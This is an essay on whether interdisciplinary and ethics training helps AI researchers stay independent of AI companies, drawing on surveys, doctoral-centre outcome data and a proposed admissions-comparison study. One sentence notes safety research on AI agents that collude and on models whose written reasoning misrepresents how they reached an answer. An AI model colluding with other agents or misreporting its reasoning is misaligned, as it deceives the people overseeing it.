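Interdisciplinary training can probably help researchers choose questions and methods that don't depend on an AI company, but it can't stop a company from ending a grant or closing an account. The claim that it helps is partly guesswork, because evaluations of ethics teaching have mostly measured what students think, and nobody seems to have tested whether interdisciplinary programmes lead graduates to do more independent research.

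### Why training might help

Few people recommend interdisciplinary training mainly as a defence against companies, but some make similar arguments. The leaders of Stanford HAI want large university teams that combine social science, ethics and design with technical AI, as a response to companies' retreat from open research. In McQuiston's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), Adam Russell, an anthropologist who then ran an AI division at the University of Southern California, argues that AI safety involves economics, public policy and anthropology as well as computer science. He wants universities to aim for social good, knowledge and truth, not just engagement and business licences. Eamonn O'Neill, who directs ART-AI, a doctoral centre for responsible AI at the University of Bath, is confident that its graduates will "advocate for and disseminate" an ethical approach in their careers.

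The British government's research funder, UKRI, has a more practical reason to pay for such training. At a 2022 meeting, representatives of its AI doctoral centres discussed which skills the country would need over the next 5 to 15 years, and multidisciplinary skills were among the main themes (UKRI, 2023). A national need for these skills would be a reason to fund the training even if every graduate joined an AI company.

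The case for training as a safeguard depends on five claims about what it does to people:

1. They learn to ask questions that companies neglect.
2. They master methods that need no special access to a company's models or data.
3. They can find good jobs outside AI companies.
4. They belong to several professional communities, so no single one can end their careers.
5. They learn to recognise conflicts of interest, including their own.

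A programme could easily succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

### Asking neglected questions

Someone who knows only one research literature will miss problems that are well known in another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how much this happens between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers.

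Some subjects appeared almost entirely in either ethics research or safety research. Ethics researchers wrote about people who cannot appeal automated decisions, and about software that manages workers. Safety researchers wrote about AI agents that collude, and about models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. The two groups shared some concerns, including poor benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what models do.

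Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without examining the tensions between them, 32 attacked the other field's approach, and 59 did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "critical bridging", working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements.

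These figures are rough. When the two researchers checked a sample themselves, they at first agreed only moderately on the scores. They agreed more after reading the language model's reasons and changing some of their own answers, so the final scores are not fully independent of the model. But even if they had missed two bridging papers for every one they found, such papers would make up only about 5 per cent of the total.

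A student who reads both literatures therefore has a good chance of noticing something that most specialists have overlooked, but may still choose a question that companies already study. About a quarter of the bridging papers dealt with reward modelling and learning, which covers ways of teaching a model what people prefer, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Delaney and colleagues found that training on human feedback was the largest topic in the companies' safety research. Researchers who cross between fields may well ask better questions about this topic, such as whose preferences should count.

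The study classified papers but did not record their authors' training. Broad expertise and company ties can go together. Kasirzadeh, one of the study's authors, for example, works in both philosophy and software at Carnegie Mellon and also lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind. The affiliation is no reason to distrust the paper, which discloses it on the first page.

### Methods that need no company's permission

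A researcher who knows how to run interviews, surveys and experiments with volunteers can study a public chatbot's effects without seeing its weights or usage records. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why they don't do such studies more often.

The survey covered 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI's interaction with society, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and related fields. Most came from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people from many disciplines. About 71 per cent worked in universities. Of the 17 interviewees, 14 worked in universities and only one in industry. People who see little value in research on humans were probably less likely to volunteer, and all of the study's authors do such research.

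Researchers in every discipline valued human research more than they practised it. For serious existing risks, those who study AI and society rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers also preferred human methods, by about 0.42 points, but their preference almost disappeared for serious future risks.

Training could remove one obstacle, uncertainty about methods. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), technical and governance researchers rated it at 1.9, more than twice the 0.87 given by those who study AI and society. But a course in interview technique won't help much with lack of time or lack of funding, which averaged 2.6 and 2.3 across all disciplines.

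Research methods can differ greatly in cost. One interviewee put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper. Another had fully planned a study, costing about $300,000, of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. Someone who learns to run studies like this may therefore no longer need a company's permission, but need a large grant instead. That is still an improvement if the money comes from a public agency, but not if only a company will provide it.

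Several interviewees doubted that companies' research is neutral. A manager at a European non-profit complained that companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that people believe the companies because they employ the best scientists. The manager pays for student fellowships at universities, partly because universities offer ethical oversight and neutrality. Another interviewee wanted companies that do risky research to behave more like academics. A third said the distrust goes both ways, since some people in AI safety think much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

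The interviewees did not assume that academic work was better. Some called existing human studies badly designed, including randomised trials of how people work with AI. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few volunteers to make a study look well grounded. A company could do the same, and a graduate trained in experimental design would be better able to notice.

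### Jobs outside AI companies

Interdisciplinary graduates do find employers that don't sell frontier models. A doctoral centre in biomedical AI at the University of Edinburgh recruited students from 2019 to 2023. By autumn 2025, 42 per cent of its graduates had gone into industry, 42 per cent into universities, 11 per cent to research organisations and 5 per cent into healthcare. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* lists AstraZeneca, Novartis and the National Health Service among their employers.

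It is hard to credit the training for this. Black and Brown (2019), in *The Contribution of Doctoral Skills within the Digital Economy*, report that 43 per cent of all students supported by the British research council for engineering and physical sciences went into business or public services, and 36 per cent into academia. The categories don't match exactly, but the Edinburgh graduates' destinations look much the same. Students who apply for a doctorate in biomedical AI may also have wanted to work in medicine from the start.

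Other centres publish less about where their graduates work. The Horizon centre at Nottingham, which combined computing with fields such as psychology and geography, had 128 graduates by April 2026. Horizon CDT's *Where are our alumni now?* lists their employers by year of entry, and the 2021 group's employers include several British universities. ART-AI reports that its graduates have successful careers in both industry and academia, but the same would be true of almost any doctoral programme in AI.

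People who feel they have no alternatives may accept nearly any job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. One respondent said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Abdalla and colleagues think ethics teaching will have the most effect when students have real alternatives. They suggest supporting those who go into non-profits, government or public-interest technology, much as some law graduates have their loans forgiven for public service.

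Interdisciplinary training could give researchers some alternatives to working for AI companies. A computer scientist who also understands medical regulation can apply to a hospital or a regulator, and so has more job options than one who knows only how to train language models. This offers less protection to someone determined to work on frontier models.

### Several professions, several gatekeepers

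A researcher with a reputation in law or psychology can fall back on that field if AI companies, and the computer scientists who work with them, become hostile. A law faculty deciding on a promotion has little reason to care whether OpenAI liked the candidate's last paper. Many researchers already belong to more than one field, at least in name. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area.

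Researchers who work in two fields may also have to satisfy two sets of reviewers. One interviewee, who works between theoretical AI and the study of how people use computers, found it difficult to establish credibility in both, partly because the two fields' publishing customs are incompatible. The interviewee also avoided human studies for fear that colleagues in a highly theoretical group would dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

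Supervisors can be a more immediate problem, even without pressure from a company. One student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another student, whose supervisor mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. If a supervisor's preferences match those of a company that hires the laboratory's students, a student has little chance of resisting both.

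On average, the researchers in the survey did not think their careers had suffered much. As barriers, they rated career impact 0.93 out of 4 and publication impact 1.0, well below time and money. But the survey reached people still in the field, so it missed anyone who had left because nobody would hire or promote them. It also relied on respondents' own impressions. A proper test would compare the grants and promotions of interdisciplinary researchers with those of equally productive specialists.

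Funders can discourage human studies without meaning to. Bo and colleagues argue that the wording of grant schemes aimed mainly at technical alignment, including Britain's publicly run Alignment Project and one run by OpenAI, deters people from proposing such studies at all. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen some movement towards funding research on AI and society.

Joint supervision by academics from different departments may be the study's most useful proposal, because it makes a student less dependent on one person. A doctoral student with a second supervisor in psychology could study how a chatbot affects lonely people even if the first supervisor consulted for its developer. Universities could arrange this without creating a new doctoral programme.

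### What ethics teaching has been shown to do

Recognising a conflict of interest should be one of the easier skills to teach. A lecturer could give students two papers, reveal afterwards who paid for them, and discuss what the authors should have declared. But the published evaluations cover ethics teaching in general, and most measure students' interest and confidence.

Harvard gave students a short survey after each ethics session in the pilot of its embedded programme, and more than 80 per cent in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting (*Embedded EthiCS*, 2018). That was a good reason to continue the programme, but students can find a session interesting and soon forget it. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from a similar programme at Northeastern University, but acknowledges that the approach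 has grown in popularity faster than the evidence for it has grown.

The University of Toronto has followed its students for longer. Three of its studies appear in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*:

- In 2022, students became more interested in ethics and more confident about raising ethical issues after two modules in an early programming course.
- In 2023, extra modules did not clearly help, and a modest number spread over a degree seemed to be enough. Abdalla and colleagues add that students' scores fell between semesters and recovered when they took another module.
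- In 2024, the researchers asked about work placements. The results suggested that the modules could help students to recognise and deal with ethical problems there, although the researchers wanted further assessment.

The 2024 study comes closest to measuring what matters for independence, because its questions were about real situations at work. But it still relied partly on students' own reports of whether the modules had helped them.

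A larger survey found a possible drawback to ethics courses. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 people in the United States who had studied computer science, more than half of them undergraduates. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could act on an ethical problem (standardised coefficient 0.30, where 0 means no link), but also had somewhat more faith that technology can solve any problem (0.17). Padiyath and colleagues worry that ethics courses may be presenting moral problems as technical puzzles.

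People who had taken a course were also more likely to believe that employers respond when staff raise ethical concerns (0.27). Padiyath and colleagues consider this a strength because people with that belief more often reported having acted on a problem at work. It could be a weakness for someone about to join an AI company, because trusting the company to listen may make them slower to notice when it has stopped, though they may also speak up sooner. The survey can't show that the courses caused either belief, because people who chose to take a course may already have been more optimistic.

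Abdalla and colleagues studied decisions as well as attitudes. Their main results cover 90 final-year students and recent graduates, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. When ranking what mattered in a job, respondents put pay first (average rank 2.31) and ethical concerns last of the six named considerations (5.01). About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some respondents had applied to a company involved in something that worried them. When given examples of what the company had done, only 55 per cent of this group said they were now less likely to apply.

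The survey does not establish that ethics teaching fails. It had no comparison group of students without such teaching, and its sample was small and recruited through departments, professors and Reddit. Most of the courses also had not tried to teach students about their moral responsibilities as future workers. Abdalla and colleagues examined syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents and found only one that did so explicitly. A course that discussed whether to accept a company's fellowship might do better.

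More encouragingly, 22 per cent of respondents had strong concerns about working for a company that violates privacy, but they thought only 1 per cent of people in their field felt the same. Teaching students together for months, as York does, could correct that kind of mistake, and people may find it easier to object when they know that others agree. Some will still be afraid. One student who helped Abdalla and colleagues with the survey asked not to be named, in case working on a paper about ethics and employers harmed their career.

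### The objections

Interdisciplinary training can help researchers spot a conflict of interest, but it does not change who pays them, and graduates still need a salary. A publicly funded doctorate offers some protection because it pays students for several years, during which they can build a reputation on work that no company chose. They are then in a stronger position to refuse a bad contract. This benefit is temporary, and it comes as much from the funding as from the training, since a specialist doctorate with the same stipend would also provide it.

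Industry partners may also shape the programmes. Black and Brown report that partners sat on the advisory boards of Britain's digital economy centres to help steer their strategy. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, a London centre, used to say in *Training the next generation of experts* that its training was designed with partners' input so that students' skills would be "relevant and valuable to industry". It now says "industry and society", which is an improvement, though the syllabus may not have changed.

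The partners' money is often less important than their advice. *Broadening horizons in the Digital Economy* (Cano, 2020) reports that more than 40 industry partners had given Nottingham's Horizon centre over £1.2 million in cash by autumn 2019. The centre had recruited more than 120 students by then, so the cash came to about £10,000 per student over ten years, less than one year's stipend. As at York, the placements and data would probably be harder to replace than the cash, so a centre that trains AI safety researchers should offer every student at least one placement outside industry.

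Broad training may leave researchers with less technical depth, which could make them less independent. Someone who can't interpret a model's internal activity has to rely on a company's engineers to explain it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that none of their 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. The usual answer is that teams need breadth more than individuals do. Bo and colleagues want technical researchers to understand the methods of human studies well enough to judge them and work with people who use them, without expecting every researcher to run such studies. That seems the right aim, but somebody on the team still needs deep technical expertise, and a four-year doctorate that spends much of its first six months on shared courses leaves less time to develop it.

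Finally, ethics teaching can serve as public relations. A university can advertise its ethics modules while placing no limits on the contracts its laboratories sign, and a company can point to the graduates it hires from a responsible AI programme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke another field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. A course can still be useful if a press office exploits it, and students can apply what they learn in Harvard's modules to Harvard itself. The danger is greatest when a university offers training in place of rules on contracts and disclosure, because teaching students to recognise a bad publication clause does not stop the university from signing one.

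### Which freedoms training could protect

Interdisciplinary training is most likely to protect researchers' freedom to choose a method. A researcher who can run experiments on people, analyse a law and study an open-weight model has several ways to answer a question, and a company can block only some of them. Training could also widen the choice of questions by showing students problems that their own field overlooks. Researchers would still need funding and a supervisor's approval for the work.

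Interdisciplinary training does much less to protect researchers' freedom to publish. A graduate may notice that a contract lets the sponsor delay a paper, and may persuade a supervisor to object, but the university signs the contract. Once it has signed, researchers with any level of training have to comply.

The freedom to speak is the hardest to judge. A second profession and a group of like-minded friends might make a researcher braver. But neither can protect a visa or a job, and a person with a family to support may reasonably stay quiet, no matter how much ethics they have studied.

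### A study that could decide the matter

The simplest test would be to compare students a doctoral centre narrowly admitted with applicants it narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar ability and interests, so later differences would probably be due to the programme. Miserocchi and colleagues made a similar comparison between accepted and rejected conference authors.

For each person, the researchers would record:

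- the topics of their papers, as judged by readers who don't know which group the author belongs to;
- whether each project needed a company's money, models or data;
- whether they disclosed their company ties, checked against public records;
- their jobs two and six years after the doctorate, along with any company offers they turned down.

One centre would be too small. Suppose 60 per cent of the rejected applicants and 40 per cent of the admitted students later took jobs at AI companies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

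*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, so *n* is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94. York plans to admit only 60 students in total, and most of them won't be borderline cases. But if all 12 centres that UKRI funded in 2023 supplied their two lowest-ranked successful applicants and two highest-ranked unsuccessful ones each year for five years, each group would have 120 people. Only some of those centres focus on safety, so the result would be about interdisciplinary AI training in general.

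Some of the rejected applicants would refuse to take part. Many would start a different doctorate, so comparing them with the admitted students would show whether this kind of training protects independence better than an ordinary doctorate. Others would go straight into industry and publish nothing, so the researchers could compare everyone's jobs, but could compare research topics only among those who stayed in research.

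A centre could get a cleaner answer by drawing lots for its last few places among candidates it can't rank. Its interviewers probably can't tell the 12th-best applicant from the 14th, but they would have to admit this before the centre could use a lottery.
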